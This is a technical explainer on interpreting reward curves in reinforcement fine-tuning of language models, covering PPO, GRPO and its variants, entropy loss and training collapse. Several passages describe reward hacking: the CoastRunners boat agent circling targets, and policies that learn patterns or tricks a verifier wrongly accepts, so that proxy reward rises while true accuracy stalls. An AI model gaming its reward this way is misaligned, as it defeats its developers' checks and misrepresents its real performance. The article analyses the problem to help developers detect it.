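# Reading reward curves in the reinforcement fine-tuning of language models

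## What a reward curve is and how it is produced

A reward curve plots the average score that a language model's answers earn at each step of reinforcement fine-tuning. A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time by assigning a probability to every token that could come next. Reinforcement fine-tuning takes a model that can already write and trains it further on its own output. The model answers the same prompt several times, and a program or another model scores the answers. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make the high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use the technique to improve models at mathematics and programming and to shape how chatbots reply. They watch the average score during a run and often judge the run, and sometimes the whole training method, by how far and how fast it climbs.

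The model being trained is called the policy, a term from older work on robots and games. Here it means a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. A rollout is one answer, or one whole attempt at a task, that the training program samples from the policy.

### One training step

Each step starts with a batch of prompts, say a few dozen maths problems. The training program samples a group of rollouts for each prompt. Because sampling is random, some rollouts on a problem reach the right answer and others do not. A scoring function gives each rollout a number, its reward. The program then subtracts a baseline, roughly the expected score on that prompt, from each reward to get the rollout's advantage. It updates the weights to raise the probability of tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lower it for those with a negative one. The program also logs the mean reward of the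 step's rollouts, which is one point on the reward curve and describes the policy before the update. The next step repeats this process with new prompts and a slightly different policy.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), for example, describes the reinforcement fine-tuning of a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model on about 144,000 questions. The run sampled 64 answers to each question, allowed at most 1,024 tokens per answer, and made a single update after each round of sampling.

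The plotted mean has a precise relation to the aim of training. As Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, the aim is to maximise the expected reward of the policy's answers. Nobody can compute that expectation exactly, so in practice an average over B sampled pairs of prompt and answer stands in for it:

Ĵ(θ) = (1/B) · Σ R(x_i, y_i)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x_i for a prompt, y_i for the sampled answer and R for the reward. The reward curve plots this average at each training step. Since the average estimates the quantity that training is meant to increase, the curve should rise. A flat curve usually points to a fault in the set-up or to tasks that are far too hard or too easy for the model. A rising curve is evidence that at least the optimiser works.

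The estimate is noisy. Suppose half of the training problems are easy, and the policy solves 90 percent of its attempts at those and 10 percent of its attempts at the rest. A batch with 60 percent easy problems will average 0.58, and one with 40 percent will average 0.42, even if the policy hasn't changed. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the guide to a training service the company is now winding down, warns for this reason that the training means of different steps "are not directly comparable". The service also logs the mean reward on a fixed validation set, which is steadier, and keeps the three saved versions of the model that score highest on that set.

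When the reward is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one, the mean reward is the share of accepted answers. If the scoring is right, this estimates pass@1, the chance that a single sampled answer is correct. More generally, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. On a single problem where each attempt succeeds with probability p, it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. A policy that solves a problem on one attempt in four has a pass@1 of 0.25 and a pass@8 of 0.90. The reward curve tracks pass@1, so it can rise a lot on problems that the model could already solve given eight tries.

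### Where the score comes from

Four sources of reward are common. A reward model is a language model trained on human comparisons to predict which answers people prefer. An answer checker extracts the final answer from a rollout and compares it with a reference. Unit tests run a program the policy wrote and check whether it behaves correctly. A judge is a language model that scores answers, often against a written rubric. Any program or model that accepts or rejects answers is called a verifier.

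Developers also combine sources of reward. OpenAI offers graders that check for an exact string, measure text similarity, use a model to assign a score or run Python code, each returning a number between 0 and 1. In one of the company's examples, where a model answers questions about a firm's security policy, half of the reward comes from a string check on a yes-or-no field and half from another model's score for the explanation.

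Training optimises a proxy reward, whatever its source. The true reward is the score that the developers intend, and experiments can only approximate it with a more trusted check, such as a larger test suite or a careful human reader. (Papers also call it the gold, clean or oracle reward.) The two can differ widely even before training begins. In OpenAI's *Exploring Model Graders for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), the task is to name a clinical outcome in one phrase, and the first combined grader gives 0.85 times the text similarity to the reference answer plus 0.15 for an exact match. "Amygdala" in place of "hippocampus" scored 0.18, and "hypopituitarism" in place of "pituitary adenoma" scored 0.48 because the spelling is similar. "Gallstone ileus" lost almost a fifth of the score because the reference has "gall stone" as two words. In one pass over 100 cases, OpenAI's model o4-mini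 averaged 0.57, although only 16 of its answers received full marks. The guide's code wrongly labels that average "accuracy", even though it includes partial credit.

For verifiers that only accept or reject, one can write the relation down. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, use two error rates: ρ⁺, the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and ρ⁻, the share of right answers that it rejects. If the errors depend on nothing except whether the answer is right, a policy with a true accuracy of p has an expected reward of

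ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) · p

If a verifier accepts 5 percent of incorrect answers and rejects 10 percent of correct ones, a policy that solves 40 percent of the problems will have a mean reward of 0.39, and one that solves 80 percent will have a mean reward of 0.73. Such errors make the curve flatter but don't change whether it rises or falls.

Verifier errors that follow a pattern in the answers, such as a format or a keyword, are more serious because a policy can learn to produce the pattern. If it does, the verifier accepts a growing share of wrong answers during training, which raises the reward curve. This is reward hacking, in which a policy gains proxy reward by exploiting errors in the proxy instead of doing the intended task.

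Reward hacking is easy to confuse with overfitting, but the two need different checks. A model that overfits does well on its training prompts and badly on new ones, by the same measure. Lambert contrasts this with over-optimisation, in which the policy really does improve at the proxy, but the proxy no longer tracks the goal. A validation set reveals overfitting but may not reveal over-optimisation, because the same grader scores the validation answers. OpenAI therefore tells its customers to read a representative set of the model's answers before deploying it, even when the validation reward looks good.

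### How scores become updates

The basic update for a token multiplies the rollout's advantage by the direction in which the weights must move to make that token more likely. Subtracting a baseline that depends only on the prompt reduces how much the sampled updates vary from batch to batch, without changing the average update. A baseline is not strictly necessary. With rewards of 0 and 1, one could reinforce the right answers and leave the wrong ones alone, but the updates would then vary a great deal. The two standard methods, PPO and GRPO, differ mainly in where they get the baseline.

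PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) is the older algorithm. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues designed it at OpenAI for simulated robots and Atari games (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017). Its baseline comes from a value function, a network trained alongside the policy to predict the remaining reward. For language models, the value function is usually another model about the size of the policy, and it makes a prediction at every token.

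PPO's other main ingredient limits how much the policy gains from moving far on one batch. Let r be the probability of a token under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced the rollout, and let A be the advantage. PPO maximises the average of

min( r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where the clip function holds r between the two bounds and ε is a small number, for instance 0.2. Consider a token that had a probability of 0.10 in a rollout with a positive advantage. Once the updates have raised it to 0.12, further increases add nothing to the objective. With a negative advantage, the objective stops paying for decreases below 0.08. If the probability has moved the wrong way, the minimum leaves the full correction in place.

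Schulman and colleagues tested PPO on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three seeds each. With ε = 0.2, it reached an average normalised score of 0.82, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 the best result. The same objective without clipping or any other penalty scored −0.39, worse than random. Clipping limits the incentive to move the ratio but does not limit the ratio itself, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out, and updates for other tokens can still move a probability past the bound. Clipping also has no effect on the first update on each batch, when the two policies are identical and r is 1, so it never takes effect in runs that make only one update per batch, as in *DeepSeekMath*.

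*DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, to get rid of the value function. A second large model takes up memory, and it is hard to train when the only reward arrives at the last token of an answer. GRPO keeps the clipped ratio and uses the other answers to the same prompt as the baseline. The advantage of answer i is

A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

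where r_i is now the reward of that answer, and every token in the answer gets the same advantage. Suppose the policy answers a problem eight times and two answers are right. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each right answer gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong answer gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. This group adds 0.25 to the average that becomes the step's point on the curve. Other results for a group of eight work out as follows.

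| Right answers out of 8 | Group mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none |

These figures use a standard deviation computed by dividing by the number of answers. Some programs divide by one less, which changes +1.73 and −0.58 to +1.62 and −0.54. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention, along with group size and the diversity of the rewards, among the factors that affect the estimate. In the first and last rows the standard deviation is zero, and programs add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. A group whose answers are all right or all wrong therefore gives the policy no learning signal, although it still counts towards the plotted mean. Later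 variants of GRPO change the division or drop such groups.

The division also removes the size of the reward differences within a group, so the advantages reflect neither that size nor the level of the reward. If the two best answers score 0.51 and the other six score 0.50, the advantages are again about +1.73 and −0.58. A difference of one hundredth, which may be just a quirk of the judge, then produces as strong an update as the difference between right and wrong. As Gupta and Joshi remark, GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including mistakes.

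Training logs usually include two other quantities that help in interpreting the reward. One is KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's answer probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. To calculate it, take the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the starting model's for each answer, and average this over answers sampled from the policy. KL divergence is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy comes to favour answers that the starting model would rarely have given. Many runs penalise it to keep the policy close to the starting model. *DeepSeekMath* subtracted an estimate of it, with a weight of 0.04, from the training objective. According to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation of a widely used training library, the library sets this weight to zero by default and logs KL divergence only when the weight is not zero, so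 a run with the default settings does not record how far the policy has moved.

Entropy measures how varied the policy's next-token choices are. At one position in the text, it is −Σ p · ln p, where p is the probability of each possible token. Two equally likely tokens give 0.69, and a 99-to-1 split gives 0.06. As entropy falls, the rollouts in a group become more alike, and more groups have the same score for every rollout. The Hugging Face library also logs the share of such groups.

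### Why developers do not watch the loss

In ordinary supervised training, developers track the loss, which measures how far the model's predictions are from a fixed set of correct ones. A falling loss means progress, at least on those data. Programs for PPO and GRPO also minimise a function called the loss, but its value does not measure progress. *Part 3* of OpenAI's course Spinning Up, the chapter on policy optimisation, gives two reasons. The data come from the policy itself and change whenever it changes, and the function does not approximate the expected reward. Its slope at the current weights points towards higher reward, which is enough for training, but its value can fall without limit on a given batch while the policy gets much worse.

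With GRPO, one can see this in the group of eight. At the first update on a batch, every ratio is 1, and the original formula gives every answer equal weight whatever its length. The loss is then minus the average advantage, which is zero for any group. Here, 2 × 1.73 − 6 × 0.58 is zero apart from rounding. The gradient is not zero, so the update still makes the two right answers more likely and the six wrong ones less likely. This probably puzzled the user who opened the forum thread *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero* with a log in which the reward and the gradient changed but the loss did not. A shrinking loss is not good news either. *The post-training instrument cluster*, a practitioner's guide, describes how the loss can go down because the answers have all become similarly mediocre.

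Researchers compared reinforcement learning methods by average reward long before anyone applied them to chatbots, and the ranking could depend on which part of the reward curve they averaged. Schulman and colleagues tested PPO against two other methods on 49 Atari games. By average reward over all of training, PPO won 30 games and its closest rival, ACER, won 18. Over the last 100 episodes of the same runs, ACER won 28 and PPO won 19.

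### The boat that did not finish the race

In most Atari games, players aim for a high score. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an early and well-known case in which the score differed from the aim. OpenAI had trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would say the aim is to finish the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. However, the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced, and they included the game in an internal benchmark for reinforcement learning systems.

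The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass so that the targets had just reappeared. Although it kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players without having to finish the course. DeepMind (2020) later used the case to illustrate the risk of shaping rewards, which are points given along the way to make a task easier to learn. The points for targets had made circling a better strategy than racing, so more training would not have corrected the agent's behavior.

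A short look at the screen showed that the agent did not race better than people, although anyone who saw only its average score would have concluded that it did. Checking a language model's behavior this way is much harder, because the model produces thousands of long answers at every step and its mistakes are less obvious. Its reward curve may rise because the answers are getting better, because the policy is exploiting errors in the reward, or because training is bringing out abilities that the model already had. Finding out which of these explains a given curve requires other measurements.

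## How changes to PPO and GRPO alter the curve

The optimisation method affects the shape of a reward curve, whatever the reward measures. Two runs with the same model, problems and verifier can climb at different speeds and level off at different heights because their methods weight the answers differently. One may collapse while the other keeps improving. Most modifications since 2025 change one or two terms of GRPO's formula, so a reader can often predict how a change should affect the curve.

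### Dr. GRPO: removing two divisions

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) proposes Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right". Dr. GRPO does not divide the advantage by the group's standard deviation. It also removes a division by answer length, which GRPO has because it averages over the tokens of each answer before averaging over answers.

GRPO divides each answer's contribution to the objective by its length, which weakens the penalty on each token of a long wrong answer. Suppose two wrong answers, one of 500 tokens and one of 4,000, each have an advantage of −0.58. Each token of the short answer contributes −0.00116 to the objective and each token of the long one −0.00015, an eighth as much. Wrong answers therefore tend to grow longer during training. Among right answers, the division favours short ones. Dr. GRPO divides by a constant instead, such as the maximum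 length allowed.

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, on competition mathematics with both GRPO and Dr. GRPO. At first, reward and answer length rose together in both runs. After the rise in reward slowed, answers kept getting longer under GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO. Dr. GRPO also produced much shorter wrong answers on the test benchmarks, with about the same accuracy. The change should therefore affect the length of answers, and the compute needed to generate them, more than the height of the reward curve. The result also weakens the common view that growing length in training logs is a sign of deeper reasoning. Five popular open-source programs for PPO also divided by answer length, although PPO's formula does not, so a run labelled PPO may have the same bias. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends Dr. GRPO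 when answers lengthen but accuracy stays flat.

The effect of the standard deviation is easy to overstate. GRPO gives very large advantages to the rare answer in a lopsided group, which can suggest that it learns most from problems that are almost always solved or almost never solved. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derived the size of the whole update. If k of G answers are right and the rewards are 0 and 1, the first update from that group is

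σ · (s₊ − s₋), with σ = √(k(G − k)) / G

Here s₊ is the average direction that makes the right answers more likely, and s₋ is the same for the wrong answers. The factor σ is the group's standard deviation, so GRPO still gives the most weight to an evenly split group. Without the division by σ, the factor is σ², and a group with one right answer in eight counts 44 percent as much as an even split, compared with 66 percent under GRPO.

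Bay and Yearick simulated training on 6,000 problems whose initial difficulties came from Big-Math, a dataset with measured solve rates. Each problem had a single adjustable number in place of a language model. After 150 steps with groups of eight, the hardest quarter of the problems had reached an average solve rate of 0.99 under GRPO and 0.88 under Dr. GRPO. Removing the division should slow the late part of the curve, when mostly hard problems remain. Some of the gap may come from Dr. GRPO's smaller steps, because the standard deviation of 0/1 rewards is at most 0.5 and dividing by it at least doubles every update. The simulation also leaves out the way progress on one problem changes a real model's answers to others.

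A developer who switches methods but keeps the old settings may get a faster or slower curve because of the change of scale rather than any change in bias. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that dropping the standard deviation can shrink advantages almost threefold in groups of eight and up to tenfold in groups of 64 to 128. Dropping the length division without substituting a constant enlarges the loss by a factor of a thousand or more. Common optimisers cancel part of such changes.

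### DAPO: wider clipping and no wasted groups

*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes changes that ByteDance and Tsinghua University made after plain GRPO brought the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to only 30 percent on AIME 2024, a competition exam. DeepSeek had reported 47 percent from the same starting model. In the plain GRPO run, the policy's entropy dropped early, and the answers in some groups were nearly identical.

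Clipping is one cause of lost variety in a policy's answers. With the usual upper bound of 1.2 on the probability ratio, a token's room for growth depends on its starting probability. A token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before its updates stop, while a token at 0.9 has a nominal bound of 1.08, which it can't reach. The bound therefore mainly restrains rare tokens, including those that could lead to new kinds of answer. DAPO raises the upper bound to 1.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.8. If every batch took a token exactly to the bound, raising it from 1 percent to 50 percent would take 22 batches with the old bound and 16 with the new one. The reward curve should keep rising for longer with the new bound because the policy keeps more variety.

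DAPO also replaces the groups that give no signal because all their answers score alike. Such groups are common. If a problem's success rate is p, a group of G answers is all right or all wrong with probability

p^G + (1 − p)^G

Bay and Yearick applied this formula to 215,608 Big-Math problems, using the solve rates of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. With groups of eight, 44 percent of the groups would give no signal, and with groups of 64, 17 percent still would. In an ordinary GRPO run, the updates also become noisier as the policy improves, because it answers more problems correctly all eight times and fewer groups remain useful. DAPO keeps sampling until it has a full batch of groups with both right and wrong answers, which should make progress per update faster and the late curve steadier.

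Replacing discarded groups took 3.5 times as many rollouts in the simulation. In their real run, Yu and colleagues still reached a given accuracy sooner because they needed fewer updates. Filtering can also change the plotted mean, which complicates comparisons with unfiltered runs. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that replacement doesn't help with the hardest problems. At a success rate of 1 percent, DAPO would discard 92 percent of the groups of eight answers and use its updates on problems of medium difficulty. The paper proposes varying the number of answers per problem instead.

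DAPO makes two further changes that concern length. The first is to average over all tokens in a group, so a long answer counts for more than a short one. The second affects answers that hit the token limit, which are usually marked wrong even if the reasoning was sound and only ran out of space. Yu and colleagues first left these answers out of the update, then added a penalty that grows over the last 4,096 of the 20,480 tokens allowed. This penalty is part of the reward, so it lowers the plotted mean reward when answers run long.

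The team added the changes one at a time and measured accuracy on AIME 2024, averaged over 32 attempts per problem. Leaving out truncated answers raised accuracy from 30 to 36 percent, wider clipping to 38, the length penalty to 41, token averaging to 42 and replacing uniform groups to 50. The last change produced the largest gain, but the team measured each change on top of the previous ones, so the gains might differ in another order. Training reward would have been a poor guide to these choices. It rose steadily in most of the team's experiments whatever the settings, and its final value often had "little correlation with the accuracy on the validation set", which the team attributed to overfitting.

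### GSPO: one ratio for the whole answer

Large runs usually split each batch of rollouts into several updates. After the first update, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the answers. To correct for this, GRPO weights each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, argues that the correction fails because it relies on a single sampled token at each position, leaving noise that builds up over long answers. The paper reports that GRPO runs on large models collapsed and often could not recover, even when restarted from an earlier checkpoint with new settings and different problems.

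Their method, GSPO, uses one ratio for the entire answer:

s = ( π(y) / π_old(y) )^(1/|y|)

Here π(y) is the probability of the answer y under the current policy, π_old(y) is its probability under the policy that generated it, and |y| is its length in tokens. The expression is the geometric mean of the token ratios, and it replaces r in the clipped objective, so every token in an answer gets the same weight and clipping removes whole answers at a time. Averaging makes the ratio vary less, so the bounds have to be very tight. Zheng and colleagues used 0.9997 and 1.0004. If one token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens becomes half as likely and the rest do not change, the mean ratio is 0.9993. This is below the lower bound, so GSPO drops the whole answer from the update, whereas GRPO would drop only that token.

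GSPO clipped a fraction of tokens about a hundred times larger than GRPO did, yet its reward curve climbed faster for the same amount of computation. The test model, built on Qwen3-30B-A3B, is a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains many small networks (the experts) and a router sends each token to a few of them. GSPO trained this model without the special procedure, explained below, that GRPO required. Alibaba used GSPO to train its Qwen3 models.

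Why GSPO improves training is less certain than the improvement itself. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) describes runs on the same kind of model with and without the sequence-level weights, keeping the sequence-level clipping in both. The two curves mostly overlapped, so the stability may come from dropping whole answers that have drifted too far, with the new weights adding little. *HISPO* (2026) points out that GSPO treats a long chain of reasoning as one unit and cannot distinguish good segments from bad ones. GSPO is still used to train agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. *ACLArena* (2026), for example, applies it at every stage of a sequence of training tasks. With GSPO, the reward curve should climb more smoothly and have fewer sharp drops, but it should reach a higher final level mainly where GRPO would have become unstable.

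### Two methods from 2026: MaxRL and ODRPO

More recent proposals change how much hard problems count. MaxRL divides the advantage by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation. If one answer in eight is right, that answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125) / 0.125 = +7, and each wrong answer gets −1. With Bay and Yearick's way of computing the update, the factor multiplying s₊ − s₋ becomes one minus the share of right answers, provided at least one is right.

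| Right answers out of 8 | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | MaxRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With MaxRL, reward should rise from its minimum faster than with GRPO and slow down more near its maximum. MaxRL also relies heavily on single successes, so a verifier that wrongly accepts one answer to a hard problem causes a very large update in the wrong direction.

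*ODRPO* (Patel, Wang and Dhillon, 2026) addresses noise from judges that score answers on a scale, such as 1 to 10. For each of 1,000 prompts, one judge scored the same eight answers 16 times. The median agreement between its rankings was only 0.61, where 1 means the same order every time. In GRPO, one outlier score shifts the mean and standard deviation for the whole group. ODRPO instead turns the score into a series of yes-or-no questions (is it at least 2, at least 3, and so on), computes an advantage for each and adds them up, with more weight on thresholds that about half the answers pass. This is meant to make progress steadier when the judge is erratic. After one pass over the training data with a seven-billion-parameter model, the best version scored modestly higher than the alternatives, averaging 0.481 on three benchmarks, against 0.469 for GRPO and 0.445 for MaxRL.

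### Plateaus and sudden jumps

Some reward curves stay near zero for a long time and then rise steeply. A simple explanation is that GRPO learns nothing from groups with no successes. If the success rate is p, the chance that a group of eight contains at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^8. This is about 8 percent when p is 1 percent, and about 57 percent when p is 10 percent.

Each success makes further successes more likely, so the process accelerates. In Bay and Yearick's model, where one number controls the success rate on each problem, the expected speed of improvement under GRPO is about 70 times higher at a success rate of 10 percent than at 1 percent, because more groups contain a success and an update of a given size changes the success rate more. The curve can therefore turn upward without anything special happening inside the policy at that moment.

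Before the reward curve rises, successes can be too rare to see on a plot. Suppose a run samples eight answers to each of 512 problems at every step, and one answer in 10,000 is right. A success turns up about every two or three steps, but the mean reward is only 0.0001. Larger groups should shorten this plateau. If 1 percent of answers are right, a group of 64 has a 47 percent chance of containing a right answer, compared with 8 percent for a group of eight. If the policy never samples a right answer, training with this reward cannot start. Liu and colleagues therefore measured pass@8 before training to check that their starting models could find rewarded answers.

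Even when a hard problem produces a mixed group, GRPO gives right answers too little credit. At a true success rate of 5 percent, groups of eight that contain a success average 15 percent right answers, so the baseline is 0.15 instead of 0.05. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that dividing by the standard deviation rescales this error but does not remove it. On easy problems, the baseline is too low and right answers get too much credit.

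The arithmetic behind a jump in reward is the same whether the policy has found a correct solution method or a rare trick that the verifier accepts, so the jump doesn't show which one it found.

### Why curves flatten: the loss of entropy

Reward curves usually rise quickly and then level off. Part of the reason is that fewer problems remain to be solved, but the policy also loses variety. Cui, Zhang and colleagues, in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025), trained eleven open models from four families with three algorithms and no KL penalty. Entropy fell almost immediately and continued towards zero. In the first 200 updates, about a twelfth of the training, it fell by 73 percent, and the models made 76 percent of their eventual gain in performance. The relation fitted a simple formula:

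R = −a · exp(H) + b

In the formula R = b − a·exp(H), R is performance on validation problems, H is the entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to each case. When the entropy reaches zero, exp(H) is 1 and performance stops at b − a. Suppose a is 1, b is 1.5 and the entropy starts at 0.3. Performance starts at 0.15 and has a ceiling of 0.50. Once 73 percent of the entropy is gone, performance is 0.42, which is 76 percent of the possible gain, as in the experiments. If the formula held generally, one could predict the final level of a run from its early steps.

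*On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) proves, for a standard form of policy, that the size of the gradient of the expected reward is at most twice the entropy. The reward curve should therefore flatten as entropy nears zero, because the policy hardly changes, even if it still gets many problems wrong.

The formula describes runs in which nobody intervenes in the entropy, so it is not a general law. Yu and colleagues found that with DAPO's wider clipping, a slow rise in entropy accompanied better performance, the opposite of what the formula predicts. Cui's team also raised its own ceiling with methods that slow the loss of entropy. verl's *Recipe*, the page on these experiments in the training library's documentation, gives average gains over GRPO of 2.0 percent for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4 percent for a 32-billion-parameter one.

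Too much entropy can also hurt performance. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) reports that in GRPO, a looser upper clipping bound made entropy rebound late in training, while a tight lower bound made it grow throughout. Mathematical performance suffered both when entropy approached zero and when it grew without control. A policy that is too random seldom produces answers worth learning from. According to *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025), DAPO's wider clipping prevents the early loss of entropy but not a later stall in performance.

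In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the reward with a coin flip to test whether low entropy causes good performance. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, several times with this random reward. With clipping, entropy fell steadily, and accuracy on held-out problems sometimes declined. Without clipping, entropy rose and accuracy often improved. In another run, which used harder problems, the policy settled into low entropy without becoming more accurate. Random rewards are an unusual case, but the result is consistent with the idea that losing entropy helps when the policy already puts most of its probability on right answers and does harm when it mostly favours wrong ones. Low entropy explains why a curve has stopped moving but does not show that the policy has become good.

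### Collapse when sampling and training software disagree

Most large runs use two programs with the same weights. One, such as vLLM or SGLang, samples answers quickly, and the other, such as Megatron, computes the updates. The two programs carry out and round their calculations differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. As a result, training updates a slightly different policy from the one that generated the answers.

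Small differences can add up over a long answer. If the training program gave every token a probability 1 percent higher than the sampling program did, the two would differ by a factor of about 21,000 on the probability of a 1,000-token answer. If the errors were random in direction, they would mostly cancel, and the typical factor would be about 1.4. The differences also affect clipping. The ratio r should be exactly 1 before the first update, but it isn't if its two probabilities come from different programs, so some tokens may already be at or beyond the clipping bounds.

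Zheng and colleagues note that the usual remedy is to recompute the old probabilities with the training program. The ratio then starts at 1, but part of the mismatch remains because a slightly different policy wrote the answers.

Mixture-of-experts models are especially sensitive, because a tiny numerical change can make the router pick a different expert and shift a token's probability abruptly. Zheng and colleagues found that after a single update to the 48-layer Qwen3 model, about 10 percent of the experts that handled a given answer had changed. This figure reflects a change in weights rather than a difference between programs, but it shows how easily the routing changes. GRPO training of the model did not converge properly until the team recorded which experts had handled each token under the old policy and forced the updated policy to use the same ones when computing the ratios. This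 procedure, called Routing Replay, requires extra memory and communication. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), which describes models trained to review scientific papers, cites the same problem as a reason for using GSPO: small updates shift the routing, the probabilities computed by the sampling and training programs diverge, and the model collapses.

GSPO is less affected by such differences because it averages them across tokens. Random errors of 1 percent per token shrink to about 0.03 percent over 1,000 tokens. Zheng and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that developers could therefore skip the recomputation and use the sampling program's probabilities directly. Their clipping bounds are only 0.03 to 0.04 percent away from 1, so errors of that size would still cause some clipping. Errors in a consistent direction would not average out.

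### Why a falling proxy reward usually points to instability

When a reward curve climbs for hours and then crashes, reward hacking is usually not the cause. Training reinforces whatever scores well under the proxy, so a policy that exploits the proxy successfully keeps its reward up. Suppose a policy solves 40 percent of its problems honestly and then finds a trick that the verifier always accepts. Answers that use the trick score above average in every group with mixed scores, so they become more common, and the mean reward climbs from 0.4 towards 1. Once every answer uses the trick, all answers in a group score the same and the gradient vanishes. The proxy curve ends high and flat, while the true reward may be close to zero.

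Gupta and Joshi define two harmful outcomes of verifier errors. The proxy reward rises in both, but the true reward stalls in a plateau and falls in a divergence. Studies of reward hacking often call the fall in true reward a "collapse". Engineers who say that a run collapsed may instead mean that the proxy fell, which requires different remedies.

A lasting fall in the proxy reward means that either the updates are making the policy worse at earning it, or the task or scoring has changed. Harder problems in the batch can lower the mean, as can answers that grow until they hit the token limit. If none of these has changed, likely causes include oversized updates, a mismatch between the generation and training programs, and runaway entropy, with gibberish and repetition in the answers. The size of the gradient, the entropy and the share of clipped tokens help to tell these causes apart.

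Gupta and Joshi describe a rebound, in which a policy's attempts to exploit the reward fail at first, become less frequent and later succeed. The failed attempts score badly and can lower the proxy reward for a while. The reward also drops when a developer closes a loophole in the middle of a run, because answers that used to pass now fail.

Training can also become unstable without changing the proxy curve. In one of the coin-flip experiments by Chen and colleagues, an eight-billion-parameter model trained without clipping improved from 65.6 to 76.6 percent on held-out mathematics problems within 100 steps. Around step 150, the gradients exploded and accuracy dropped sharply. The reward curve could not show the improvement or the crash because the rewards were random, with an expected mean of 0.5 throughout.

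## What must match before two reward curves can be compared

Reward curves can show which training method is better only if they measure the same thing under the same conditions. Papers on new methods often plot several curves together and conclude that the highest or steepest one belongs to the best method. But a curve's height and slope also depend on how developers compose the reward, which prompts they average over, how they smooth the result and what they put on the horizontal axis. A difference in any of these can change the curve as much as a real improvement would.

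### Points for things other than the answer

Many rewards add up points for several properties of a rollout. Suppose a right answer earns 0.8 and the required format earns 0.2. If training raises the share of well-formatted rollouts from 10 to 95 percent, the curve rises by 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.17, even if the policy solves no more problems than before.

Studies weight these parts very differently. In *TIER*, Kulkarni, Lu and colleagues (2026) train a model to answer questions by chaining calls to software tools. Their reward has ten points: one for output that parses, three for using the tools' names and parameters properly, one if every call runs and five for the correct final answer. They scale the total to between 0 and 1, so a policy that never answers correctly can still reach 0.5. If every correct answer earns all ten points, a mean reward of 0.72 could correspond to anywhere from 44 to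 72 percent correct answers, depending on how much partial credit the wrong answers receive.

When a reward includes points for formatting, a model can come first on reward without coming first on accuracy. Ghosh, Bhargava and colleagues (2026) trained three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, in *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models*. The largest, DeepSeek-7B, earned the highest reward in training and evaluation. The smallest, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that already had training in long reasoning, gave the most correct answers. The reward gave 2.0 points for a correct answer and up to 1.7 for features such as correctly placed tags and the presence of a number. For example, a model with 60 percent correct answers and perfect formatting would average 1.2 + 1.7 = 2.9 points, while one with 80 percent correct answers and 0.7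 points for formatting would average 1.6 + 0.7 = 2.3.

This probably explains much of the reversal. The small model's answers averaged 450 to 500 tokens against a limit of 512, so many of them must have been close to running out of tokens before the closing tags. The other two models used about 150 to 180 tokens. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, reward and accuracy ranked the three models in the same order, but the training reward rose considerably while accuracy changed only modestly.

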